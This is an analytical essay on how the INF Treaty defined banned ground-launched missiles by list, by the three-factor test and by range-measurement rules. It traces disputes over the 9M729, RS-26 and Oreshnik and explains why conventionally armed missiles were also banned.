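# How the INF Treaty defined the missiles it banned, and what the definition left out

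## The treaty and its tests for a banned missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Over the next three years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The ban had no end date, and after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia and other successor states took over the Soviet obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

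### The missiles behind the treaty

The dispute began when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20 missile in 1977. Its predecessors, the SS-4 and SS-5, carried one warhead each, needed fuelling shortly before launch and often sat in silos, as Anderson and Nelson (2019) explain in *The INF Treaty*. The SS-20 used solid fuel, had a mobile launcher and carried up to three warheads. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* (1987) puts its range at 5,000 kilometres, while the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives 4,000. At either range, it could hit most of NATO's European members from Soviet territory. European governments worried that the United States would not risk its own cities to respond to such a strike.

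On 12 December 1979, NATO responded with the dual-track decision to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The plan called for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 BGM-109G cruise missiles. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate these missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks two years later, when the first American missiles arrived, and returned in March 1985. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban that also covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. American negotiators had pressed for limits on these shorter-range missiles from the start to close a gap, because the Soviet SS-12 and SS-23 could perform many of the SS-20's missions.

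The treaty covers two types of missile, ballistic and cruise. A ballistic missile burns its rocket motors early in the flight and then coasts along an arc, like a thrown stone. Article II defines it as "a missile that has a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path". A cruise missile resembles a small pilotless aeroplane, with wings and an engine that keeps running, and the treaty defines it by its use of "aerodynamic lift". One cruise missile, the BGM-109G, flew at about 500 miles an hour and could cover roughly 1,500 miles (2,400 kilometres), according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *General Dynamics/McDonnell Douglas BGM-109G Gryphon*. The treaty measures the ranges of the two types by different rules because a cruise missile can turn in flight, while a ballistic missile follows a predictable path.

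### A list for existing missiles

The treaty banned missiles by name and by description. Article III, in the Arms Control Association's copy of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), names eight existing types. The table below lists them with the numbers destroyed, as reported in *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that carried out the treaty's inspections.

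| Missile (Soviet designation) | Owner | Kind | Class in the treaty | Destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SS-20 (RSD-10) | Soviet Union | Ballistic | Intermediate-range | 654 |
| SS-4 (R-12) | Soviet Union | Ballistic | Intermediate-range | 149 |
| SS-5 (R-14) | Soviet Union | Ballistic | Intermediate-range | 6 |
| SS-12 (OTR-22) | Soviet Union | Ballistic | Shorter-range | 718 |
| SS-23 (OTR-23) | Soviet Union | Ballistic | Shorter-range | 239 |
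| Pershing II | United States | Ballistic | Intermediate-range | 234 |
| BGM-109G | United States | Cruise | Intermediate-range | 443 |
| Pershing IA | United States | Ballistic | Shorter-range | 169 |

More than half of the Soviet missiles in the table are shorter-range ones, which the original zero proposal did not include. The Soviet column is 80 short of 1,846 because it leaves out 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, which the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed. Article III does not name them, but a separate clause in Article X required the parties to destroy missiles that had been tested but not deployed within six months. That clause also covered an American missile, the Pershing IB.

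Crews destroyed the missiles by burning rocket stages, cutting airframes in half or blowing missiles up, while the other side watched. An inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes Soviet engineers detonating the last two SS-20s in front of American inspectors on 12 May 1991. The treaty eliminated the delivery vehicles but let each side keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems and use them in other weapons.

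Nobody had to measure a Pershing II to know that the ban covered it, because the treaty named it, and the rules for working out range apply only to missiles "not listed in Article III". But a list alone would have left either country free to build much the same missile under a new designation. The drafters wanted a ban of unlimited duration, so they also needed a description of the missiles it covered.

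### Three tests for everything else

Article II defines a "ground-launched ballistic missile (GLBM)" as "a ground-launched ballistic missile that is a weapon-delivery vehicle". The definition repeats its own term, but the final condition makes the abbreviation narrower than the ordinary phrase. A ballistic missile that is launched from the ground but delivers no weapon is not a GLBM. The treaty narrows the term "ground-launched cruise missile", or GLCM, in the same way.

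In January 1988 the State Department explained the treaty to the Senate in an article-by-article analysis, which forms part of the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). The analysis reduces the definition to three factors:

1. The missile is ground-launched.
2. It is a weapon-delivery vehicle, meaning that a party has flight-tested or deployed its type to deliver a weapon.
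3. Its range is at least 500 kilometres and no more than 5,500.

A missile has to meet all three before the ban applies. The nature of the warhead, nuclear or conventional, is not among them.

| Missile | Ground-launched? | Weapon-delivery vehicle? | Range of 500 to 5,500 km? | Banned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pershing II | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomahawk fired from a ship | No | Yes | Yes | No |
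| Space rocket | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Intercontinental missile (SS-25) | Yes | Yes | No, longer | No |

Each of the three legal missiles fails a different test, and failing one is enough to make a missile legal. The Air Force museum calls the banned BGM-109G "almost identical" to the Navy's sea-launched Tomahawk, but the United States destroyed 443 BGM-109Gs and kept using the Tomahawk. The space rocket was legal only because of its purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes that the treaty did not cover a rocket that nobody had designed or tested to deliver weapons, even if it was launched from land and flew a distance within the banned range.

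The treaty permitted the Soviet SS-25 because it was an intercontinental missile, but its first stage looked from the outside like that of the banned SS-20. Article VI bans the production of stages for banned missiles as well as whole missiles, so without a special provision every SS-25 first stage leaving the factory would have looked like evidence of cheating. The article therefore lets a party produce a permitted missile with one such look-alike stage, provided that the stage is not interchangeable with the banned one and that no other stage is similar. In return, the United States could keep inspectors permanently at the gate of the plant in Votkinsk where the Soviet Union had assembled both missiles. During the years of destruction, it could also ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs of SS-25 garages so that it could look inside by satellite.

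The treaty also divides the band at 1,000 kilometres. Missiles with a range of 1,000 kilometres or less are "shorter-range", and those with a longer range are "intermediate-range". The distinction mattered mostly for timing, since the parties had 18 months to destroy the first group and three years to destroy the second. After those deadlines, the ban was in effect the same for both groups, and neither side could possess, produce or flight-test the missiles or make launchers for them.

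### One proven case settles the type

Suppose a country owns 200 missiles that look alike. It admits that it flew one with a dummy warhead but insists that the other 199 are research rockets. Under the definition alone, an accuser would have to prove the purpose of each missile separately, which satellites cannot do.

Article VII prevents this with what the State Department's analysis, which the White House sent to the Senate, calls type rules. Under paragraph 1, if a party has flight-tested or deployed a missile for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counts as a weapon-delivery vehicle. Under paragraph 2, if one GLBM is intermediate-range, all GLBMs of its type count as intermediate-range. Paragraphs 7 and 8 apply the same idea to launchers. According to the analysis, a party need show only that "merely one missile of that type" has had the relevant test or deployment. Altering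 the remaining missiles for another purpose does not exempt them.

The drafters tied the legal status of a whole missile type to flight tests because these were the events that the other country was most likely to observe. According to the analysis, the Soviet Union could not adequately test a secretly built missile without the United States probably noticing, and without realistic tests it could not have much confidence that the missile worked. A definition based on design purpose or the owner's intentions would have given inspectors nothing to look for.

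The counting rules also shift the burden of proof to the missile's owner. The Soviet Union kept its missiles in launch canisters, which conceal what is inside. Under Article VII, a canister of the type used for a banned intermediate-range missile counts as a complete missile unless its owner can convince the other country that no such missile is inside. For missiles moved in pieces, the longest stage counts as the whole missile, and for cruise missiles the airframe does.

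Because the treaty's rules applied to whole types, a single test could have large consequences. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports a Russian complaint about HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher that fires the new Precision Strike Missile. The US had tested that missile beyond 499 kilometres in 2021. The Russian foreign ministry argued that, had the treaty still been in force, using HIMARS to fire this missile would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the ban.

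The tests also depend on the word "type", which Article II leaves undefined. This hardly matters for the missiles on the list, because the parties exchanged technical data and photographs of each one. For a new missile, it can decide whether the treaty bans it. An accuser who has seen one missile fly far and another leave a mobile launcher still has to establish that the two are the same type.

### Four things that people call loopholes

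The word "loophole" covers at least four situations in arguments about this treaty, and they call for different responses.

Ship-launched and air-launched missiles are a *scope exclusion*, a kind of weapon that the parties knowingly left outside the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, an early Soviet proposal would have covered American sea-launched cruise missiles and some of the aircraft based in Europe, but the final treaty covered neither. Intercontinental missiles are also a scope exclusion. At the 1988 Senate hearings, a senator asked Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci whether the Soviet Union could still hit Europe with other weapons. Carlucci agreed that it could retarget its strategic missiles and added that nothing in the treaty prevented this. A scope exclusion may be unwise, but a country that uses one is not violating the treaty or stretching its wording.

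An *exemption* concerns an item that the definition covers or might cover, but that a separate clause allows on stated conditions. Article VII contains three important exemptions. Paragraph 3 exempts missiles developed and tested "solely" to intercept objects that are not on the earth's surface, such as anti-aircraft and anti-satellite missiles. Paragraph 11 permits test launches of naval and air-launched missiles from land, and paragraph 12 permits certain research rockets. Unlike an exclusion, an exemption can be lost. Paragraph 11 requires a fixed launcher at a test site, used only for tests and distinguishable from the launchers of banned missiles. A party that fires the same naval missile from an operational truck loses the exemption, and the launch is a breach if the missile's range is within the band.

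An *ambiguity* is wording that supports two readings, so that each party can claim to comply. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile begins with "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" and in effect requires wings. Read literally, this describes a large armed drone, which takes off from a runway, fires its weapons and returns. The definition fits a drone less naturally if one assumes that a missile flies only one way. Russia has taken the literal reading and charged that American armed drones are equivalent to ground-launched cruise missiles, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) records. More inspection would not settle this, because both sides already know what a drone is and disagree about whether the definition covers it.

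A *violation*, the plainest of the four, occurs when a party builds, tests or keeps an item that meets the definition and is not covered by an exemption. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of this over a cruise missile that it later identified as the 9M729. According to the American account, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which paragraph 11 allows for a naval or air-launched missile, and then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look lawful by itself, but the United States said that together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

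At a meeting in December 2017, Russia answered the charge of violation by claiming that paragraph 11 exempted the disputed tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). A year later, a Russian deputy foreign minister said instead that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander, a Russian ground-launched system, and had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. Both answers can be true only if the long-range tests used a different missile, because paragraph 11 never protects a missile meant for use from the ground. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* suggests that the exemption may make the violation less clear-cut than American reports imply. This is persuasive for any single fixed-launcher test, but much less so if the United States is right that both series of tests used the same missile. The United States has not published its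 evidence for this in full.

The sorting also affects how easily the parties could have repaired a gap. The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission, a joint body where they could raise compliance questions and agree on technical changes to the inspection and destruction procedures without going back to their legislatures. The definitions and type rules were in the treaty's own articles, so changing them required an amendment, which had to be ratified. Anderson and Nelson think this sort of rigidity may have helped undo the treaty, along with the spread of intermediate-range missiles to countries that had never signed it.

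## Range: how 500 and 5,500 kilometres were measured

The ban covered ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and divided missiles into two classes at 1,000 kilometres. Of these three figures, only the 5,500-kilometre limit has a clear source.

### Where the three numbers came from

The figure of 5,500 kilometres matches the definition of an intercontinental missile in SALT II, a Soviet-American agreement on long-range nuclear forces that never entered into force. SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), classed a land-based ballistic missile as intercontinental if it could fly farther than the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. The treaty gives that distance, roughly the distance from Maine to the Kola Peninsula, as 5,500 kilometres. The formula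 was already several years old, since a draft in the Ford Library's material on the 1974 Vladivostok summit contains it almost word for word. The figure depends on the choice of borders, which leaves out Alaska. Alaska lies less than 100 kilometres from Russia across the Bering Strait, so a missile with a far shorter range could still cross from one country to the other.

The State Department put the SS-20's range at 5,000 kilometres, just short of the SALT II line, so that treaty did not limit it. The INF Treaty banned missiles with ranges up to and including 5,500 kilometres, and the SALT II definition starts immediately above that. The match suggests that the INF negotiators took the number from SALT II, and it is hard to think of another source for so specific a figure. However, they did not adopt its way of measuring range. SALT II defines an intercontinental missile by the range of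 which it is "capable", while the INF Treaty classifies a new ballistic missile by how far it has actually flown.

There is less evidence for why the line between the two classes of missile was set at 1,000 kilometres. The entries on these classes in the article-by-article analysis that the White House sent to the Senate give no reason for it. The talks began with the longer-range missiles, and the negotiators later added the shorter-range ones as a new category, according to *INF Treaty*, a reference page by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered to eliminate the shorter-range missiles in Europe and Asia. The Congressional Research Service gives their range as 300 to 600 miles, or about 500 to 1,000 kilometres. So the line probably separates the missiles the talks first covered from those added later.

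The 500-kilometre floor was the lower limit of the shorter-range missile category. *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), a history of the talks, records that the Soviet Union proposed a freeze on deployments of these missiles around the time of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The following spring, the Soviet Union offered to give them up. Below them in range were the short-range nuclear forces that both alliances kept for use near a front line. In his letter submitting the treaty to Reagan, Secretary of State George Shultz defined those forces as having a range under 500 kilometres and said that the treaty would not affect American cooperation with allies on them.

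This explains why there was a floor, but not why it was 500 kilometres rather than 400 or 600. There was a precedent for 600, which SALT II used as its threshold for cruise missiles and for ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. The negotiators chose 500 instead, so the treaty also covered missiles with ranges between 500 and 600 kilometres.

### The two measuring rules

Paragraph 4 of Article VII defines the range of a missile that Article III does not name. The range capability of a ground-launched ballistic missile is "the maximum range to which it has been tested". For a ground-launched cruise missile, it is "the maximum distance which can be covered by the missile" while "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". The parties measure this distance by tracing the missile's whole route on the surface of the globe.

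The treaty uses the term "range capability" for both types of missile, but the term is misleading for ballistic missiles, because their range is based only on past flights. The cruise missile rule does measure capability, because it uses the distance that "can be covered". A cruise missile that has never flown 500 kilometres is still illegal if it carries enough fuel to fly that far.

Because the flight path is projected onto the earth, the measured distance includes turns but not changes in height. A cruise missile that flew ten laps of a 100-kilometre circuit would have covered 1,000 kilometres, even if it came down beside its launcher. Paragraph 4 specifies a "standard design mode" because the distance also depends on how the missile flies. A jet engine generally burns more fuel per kilometre in the dense air near the ground, so an owner free to choose the altitude could fly the missile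 low to reduce its measured range. But the paragraph does not define the mode, and two honest engineers could disagree about it.

The drafters copied the cruise missile rule word for word from an agreed statement attached to SALT II. SALT II also provided that a cruise missile with a range under 600 kilometres could avoid being classified as a longer-range type only if it differed from that type in "externally observable design features". Article VII of the INF Treaty has no such clause for cruise missiles, so a party could claim that a missile which looked like a long-range one carried less fuel.

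The two rules also require different information from an observer. A ballistic missile's tested range can be calculated from the launch and landing points of a single flight. A cruise missile's landing point is much less useful, because the missile may have turned on the way or come down with fuel left. The Congressional Research Service notes that one flight would probably not provide enough data to estimate a cruise missile's maximum range. The observer would also need to know how much fuel the missile holds, how much it weighs and how it normally flies.

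### A cruise missile that never flies 500 kilometres

Suppose that a country tests a new ground-launched cruise missile ten times and never flies it farther than 480 kilometres. The missile weighs 1,500 kilograms at launch, of which 450 are fuel. In the longest test it burns 120 kilograms, so it travels 4 kilometres on each kilogram:

480 km ÷ 120 kg × 450 kg = 1,800 km

The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the missile becomes lighter as it burns fuel and then needs less to cover each kilometre. The standard range equation for jet aircraft allows for this by using the logarithm of the ratio between starting and final weight:

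480 km × ln(1,500 ÷ 1,050) ÷ ln(1,500 ÷ 1,380) ≈ 2,050 km

The missile is intermediate-range under either calculation, so the treaty bans it and every other missile of its type. A ballistic missile with the same test record would be legal, because its range capability would be 480 kilometres.

The owner can easily calculate the range because it knows the fuel figures. An observer with radar can measure the missile's path and speed but not how much fuel it holds. In this example, the legal limit falls at about 125 kilograms of fuel. A missile holding 120 kilograms is legal, with a range of 480 kilometres, while one holding 130 is illegal, with a range of about 520. Photographs of the airframe might show room for far more fuel, but the owner can answer that a larger warhead takes up the space. Russia's claim that the 9M729 had flown less than 480 kilometres raised this problem because a short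 flight alone could not prove that a cruise missile was legal.

Russia had tested an earlier cruise missile, the R-500, to 360 kilometres, but some outside analysts thought its maximum range was several times longer. If they had been right, the missile could have violated the treaty without ever flying as far as 500 kilometres. American officials said the R-500 was not the missile in their complaint against Russia.

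An accuser can therefore prove a ballistic missile's range from one observed flight, but the owner can keep the missile outside the banned range by holding every test below 500 kilometres or by making one flight beyond 5,500. Short tests give a cruise missile's owner no legal advantage, but an accuser may never obtain the data needed to show how far the missile can fly.

### Staying just under 500 kilometres

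The inclusion of the SS-23, a mobile missile known in the Soviet Union as the Oka, became controversial there after the treaty was signed. According to the Soviet view recorded by NTI, the missile had never flown 500 kilometres in a test and was listed only because the United States had insisted. If that is correct, applying the general rule would have given the SS-23 a range capability below 500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union could have kept the 239 it destroyed.

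But the general rule for measuring range did not apply to missiles listed in the treaty, so the SS-23's test record had no legal effect. Listed missiles were banned however far they flew before or after the signing, so the Soviet Union could not have kept the SS-23 by promising to fly it only 400 kilometres.

The Soviet objection is a reasonable complaint about the bargain, but it does not show a drafting mistake. A ballistic missile can usually fly farther than its longest test flight if it carries a lighter warhead. Listing the SS-23 by name removed the need to prove how far it could fly, and the Soviet leadership accepted the list. Without it, the American side would have had to rely on a rule that depended on which tests the Soviet Union chose to run.

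The treaty did not list missiles that came later, and both countries developed some with ranges close to the 500-kilometre limit. Russia tested the ballistic missiles for its Iskander system to less than 500 kilometres, which raised no compliance issue. Liang reports that the US Army's Precision Strike Missile had a design maximum of 499 kilometres. That figure came from the treaty's limit and had no technical basis.

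In October 2021, two years after the treaty ended, the United States flew the missile beyond that maximum. The short interval suggests that the design had some range to spare, although the Army may also have altered the missile in between. Under the ballistic missile rule, spare range would not have been a violation as long as the Army did not demonstrate it.

American forces first fired the Precision Strike Missile in combat during the 2026 war with Iran (Fletcher, 2026, *US launches Precision Strike Missiles in Iran war in first combat use*). On 29 September 2026 the Army signed agreements with five companies for prototypes of a fourth version, which is to hit moving targets on land and at sea more than 621 miles (1,000 kilometres) away (Sampson, 2026, *US Army selects five companies for PrSM development*). The companies are to compete in test flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years.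 With the fourth version, the missile's range, which began one kilometre below the treaty's minimum, would exceed the shorter-range class and fall in the intermediate-range class.

### Intercontinental missiles at shorter distances

The upper limit is difficult to apply because a ballistic missile that can fly 10,000 kilometres can also hit a target 2,000 kilometres away. Its owner can shorten its flight by sending it on a steeper or flatter arc than the most efficient one, loading it with a heavier payload, or using only part of its fuel. William Schneider, a witness at the 1988 Senate hearings, warned that the Soviet Union could shorten the range of its SS-25 by "thrust termination", which means stopping the rocket's thrust before the motor has burned out. He said it had already used the technique on the older SS-11.

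The Reagan administration did not dispute this. Carlucci told the senators that aiming Soviet strategic missiles at Europe would cause "some disruption to their programming" and that the United States could do the same. Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, testified that Soviet intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and aircraft could carry out the SS-20s' missions.

As Kissinger's point implies, the treaty did not put any European city out of Soviet reach. It did make the threat harder to maintain, because an intercontinental missile aimed at Europe cannot also be aimed at the United States, whereas the SS-20 threatened Europe without using up any of the intercontinental force. Closing the gap completely would have meant banning intercontinental missiles too, which neither government was offering.

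A narrower remedy would have been to forbid intermediate-range test flights by intercontinental missiles. The Congressional Research Service points out that the treaty did not address such flights if the missile had flown beyond 5,500 kilometres in another test. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, wrote that countries had always tested intercontinental missiles over intermediate and even minimal distances. That practice makes it hard to tell an ordinary test from preparation for an intermediate-range role.

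### One long flight and the RS-26

In 1988, several senators asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile much like the SS-20, fly it past 5,500 kilometres, and then test it at the shorter distances for which it was really intended. Administration officials acknowledged that it could do so without violating the treaty.

Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a missile flown more than 5,500 kilometres even once would be a strategic missile, and that the treaty would not cover it however many shorter flights followed. This is the natural reading of the rule, because a ballistic missile normally flies only once. The greatest tested range therefore has to apply to the type rather than to an individual missile, and one flight is enough to establish it.

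Under Glitman's reading, a country could also fly a missile once beyond 5,500 kilometres with an unrealistically light payload, then deploy it with a payload too heavy for it to carry that far.

After the hearings, the State Department amended the answer in a letter to the Foreign Relations Committee. The letter introduced the term "configuration" for the combination of booster stages, post-boost vehicle (a small final stage that aims the warheads one after another) and re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads on the way down). If the long flight used a configuration "unlike that used for remaining tests of the system", the missile in its intermediate-range form could count as a new type, which the treaty would ban. If the long and short flights used the same configuration, the missile was clearly outside the ban.

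The department did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed, and its letter to the Senate did not bind the Soviet Union. Article VII's range rule does not mention configurations, and the department's argument depends on the undefined word "type". The qualification is sensible policy, but Moscow had good legal grounds for rejecting it. This is an ambiguity in the sense used earlier, and American officials knew about it before the Senate voted.

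Two decades later the RS-26, a Russian mobile missile also called the Rubezh, brought the question to life. The Congressional Research Service lists four flight tests from unclassified reports:

| Date | Route | Distance | Reported payload | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2011 | Plesetsk to Kura | 5,800 km planned | One warhead | Failed |
| May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kura | 5,800 km | One warhead | Succeeded |
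| October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | One warhead | Succeeded |
| June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | "New combat payload", possibly several warheads | Succeeded |

On Glitman's reading, the May 2012 flight settled the matter, and Dvorkin (2013) took this position in *About the Complaints Made Regarding Russia's Alleged Violations of Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*. He accepted that the disputed launch had carried several warheads over an intermediate distance, but argued that the strategic-range flight with a single warhead rebutted the charge. He added that, by the accusers' logic, one could make the same complaint about any intercontinental missile.

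According to reports, the missile tested in October 2012 carried one warhead, as the missile on the long flight had. If the reports are right and the two missiles did not otherwise differ, that test was lawful even under the stricter American reading in the State Department's letter. Under that reading, the legality of the June 2013 test depends on whether the new payload made the missile a different configuration.

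There are technical reasons to be suspicious of the RS-26's long flight. It passed the 5,500-kilometre limit by only 300 kilometres. By the usual formula for an efficient ballistic arc, that takes only about 2 per cent more speed, so a moderately heavier payload could eliminate the excess range. Russian press reports described the RS-26 as a development of the Topol-M and Yars missiles, both of which fly much farther, and said that it was meant to carry several warheads. A missile that barely reached intercontinental range with one warhead may well have been unable to reach it with its intended load.

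Russia had a plausible innocent reason for using the shorter, 2,050-kilometre route. It tests its missile-defence radars at Sary-Shagan, so a missile designed to get past such defences would have to fly there to be tested against them. Russia had also sent older SS-25s along the same route. But this does not establish whether the RS-26 could have flown beyond 5,500 kilometres with the payload it carried in June 2013.

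The United States never formally accused Russia of violating the treaty with the RS-26. The State Department's 2018 compliance report called it an intercontinental ballistic missile and distinguished it from the cruise missile to which the United States objected. Russia could take the RS-26 outside the INF ban with one long flight, but any deployed RS-26s would then have counted as intercontinental missiles towards the limits of New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic forces.

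### The Oreshnik

In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The US government says Russia based it on the RS-26. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, describes it as probably the first two stages of a Yars-type intercontinental missile with a payload of up to six nuclear warheads or containers of flechettes, small metal darts. The missile that hit Dnipro carried 36 inert flechettes. With several warheads, the Oreshnik probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres.

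The INF Treaty had ended five years earlier, so Russia did not violate it by building or firing the missile. The missile's reported descent from the RS-26 makes the suspicions of 2013 look better founded, since a design that Russia had described as intercontinental apparently became an intermediate-range weapon. It does not prove that Russia intended this from the start, because engineers could have adapted the RS-26 after the treaty ended.

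If the treaty had still been in force, the Oreshnik's legality would have depended on the question that the State Department left open in 1988. The missile would have been illegal if it was a separate type that had never flown beyond 5,500 kilometres. If Russia had presented it as an RS-26 with a different payload, Glitman's reading would have made it legal, but the department's letter would not have. The range estimate of 3,500 kilometres would not have mattered, because the treaty counted only flights for a ballistic missile. Lewis and Stein noted in *The Oreshnik IRBM* (2024) that the Dnipro strike covered less than an intermediate-range distance. That strike alone would have been a poor guide to the missile's range.

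Vladimir Putin announced in August 2025 that serial production of the Oreshnik had begun. By September 2026 Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine three times, according to *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026). That month Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the 101st Missile Brigade, which is equipped with the Oreshnik, were in Belarus, as *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026) reported. In an interview that Lenta.ru covered on 18 November, Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the deployment a forced response to the militarisation of European Union countries (*Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии*, 2026).

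Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify the likely base, a former airfield near Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border. A missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres could reach most of NATO's European members from there, as the SS-20 once could from Soviet territory.

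## Payload: why conventional warheads were covered

The Oreshnik that hit Dnipro carried inert metal darts, but the same missile can carry nuclear warheads. This difference would not have mattered under the INF Treaty, which banned missiles within its range limits whatever they carried, even though its everyday name refers to nuclear forces.

### A definition without the word "nuclear"

The word "nuclear" does not appear in Article II, which defines the missiles the treaty bans. It is also missing from the treaty's formal title, which refers to the elimination of "Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles". The word does appear in the preamble, where the parties acknowledge that nuclear war would be devastating, and in the rules for destroying missiles.

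Those definitions depend on the term "weapon-delivery vehicle". In the text that the Los Angeles Times (1987) printed, a missile meets this term if a party has "flight tested or deployed" its type "for weapon delivery". In the State Department's analysis, which the White House sent to the Senate, this means a test or deployment "with any type of warhead device or simulation thereof". A missile therefore counts whether it has flown with high explosive or a dummy warhead. The inclusion of dummy warheads later caused trouble over target rockets.

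The Soviet Union had proposed a definition of this kind in the draft treaty it presented in Geneva on 27 April 1987. The draft "omitted any distinction between nuclear and conventional", according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a history of the talks prepared for the Senate. The Soviet Union probably had a military reason as well as a legal one, because the United States was ahead in the precise guidance that makes a conventional cruise missile worth firing over long distances.

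The two governments also had to decide whether a party could convert a missile instead of destroying it, an option the United States had wanted to keep. In June 1987 General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry told Glitman that he would take a proposal for a complete ban back to Moscow if the United States agreed to destroy its missiles rather than convert them. The United States gave up conversion the following month. Neither country could then keep its existing missiles by replacing their nuclear warheads with conventional ones.

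Even where the treaty set limits in numbers of warheads, the parties didn't have to examine any, because they multiplied the number of missiles by a figure agreed for each type. An SS-20 counted as three warheads whatever was actually on it. Twenty-nine months after the treaty entered into force, each side's deployed intermediate-range missiles could count for no more than 180 warheads, so a force made up only of SS-20s could include up to 60 missiles.

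### Why a nuclear-only ban was hard to verify

Officials in the Reagan administration defended the ban on conventional missiles as a matter of verification. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. The same missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.
2. Satellites cannot tell which one it carries, and inspectors could do so only by examining the missile more closely than its owner would allow.
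3. A party could therefore keep nuclear missiles while calling them conventional, and the other party could not prove otherwise.

If all three are true, a ban on nuclear missiles alone cannot be enforced, and the parties have to give up both kinds.

The Tomahawk family supports the first premise, because the US Navy had both nuclear and conventional versions of a missile almost identical to the BGM-109G. Critics of the treaty did not dispute this. They wanted a conventional missile of the kind the United States was about to destroy.

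The second premise depends on what an observer can see. The drafters based their counting rules on the features satellites could most easily detect, such as canisters and a missile's longest stage. Inspectors at the monitored plants in Votkinsk and Magna, Utah, could image every missile canister that left and open eight a year to measure the stages inside. These procedures check size, but two missiles of the same size can carry different warheads.

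An inspector could in principle have used a radiation detector to look for nuclear material, but finding none would have shown only that the missile was not carrying a nuclear warhead that day. To rule out a later switch to a nuclear warhead, inspectors would have had to study the missile's insides to learn whether it could accept one. The Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles* quoted an unnamed official as saying that nobody wanted Soviet inspectors "peeking into how our cruise missiles are constructed and wired". The obstacle was therefore partly political, because more intrusive inspections might have worked better but would have revealed American secrets along with Soviet ones.

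The negotiators had already faced a similar choice over how many missiles to allow. Until July 1987 both sides expected to keep enough missiles for 100 warheads each, and the United States wanted the right to inspect any site where extra missiles might be hidden. Once the Soviet Union agreed to give up all of these missiles, American officials decided that the added certainty did not justify giving the Soviets access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency noted that a complete ban is simpler to monitor than a treaty that lets each side keep some missiles. An exemption for conventional missiles would have let each side keep some again, and the United States would have needed the inspections it had just decided to do without.

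Allowing conventional versions would also have weakened the ban on flight tests. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, told senators that any SS-20s the Soviet Union hid would become "useless" because it could not test-fly them. Test flights of conventional versions would have kept the shared airframe, engine and guidance in working order for a nuclear version too.

The argument is convincing about what the parties could verify, but it does not show whether a verified ban was worth the loss of conventional missiles, which depends on how useful those missiles would have been.

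### Richard Perle's objection

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense until 1987, helped devise the negotiating formula that led to the treaty. He thought conventional cruise missiles would have been very useful, and he opposed the ban on them inside the government but lost.

On 4 February 1988 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this ban was "the single most serious defect" in the treaty, because it would deprive American commanders of a highly accurate long-range weapon that could replace a nuclear one. He asked the Senate to amend the treaty to let the United States have non-nuclear ground-launched cruise missiles, though he still supported ratification.

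Perle's case has some force even for someone mainly concerned about nuclear war. If a commander can destroy an airfield or a bridge with a conventional missile, he has less reason to ask for a nuclear strike. However, the BGM-109Gs that the United States was about to scrap in Europe were all nuclear, so Perle was defending a conventional missile that it might have built.

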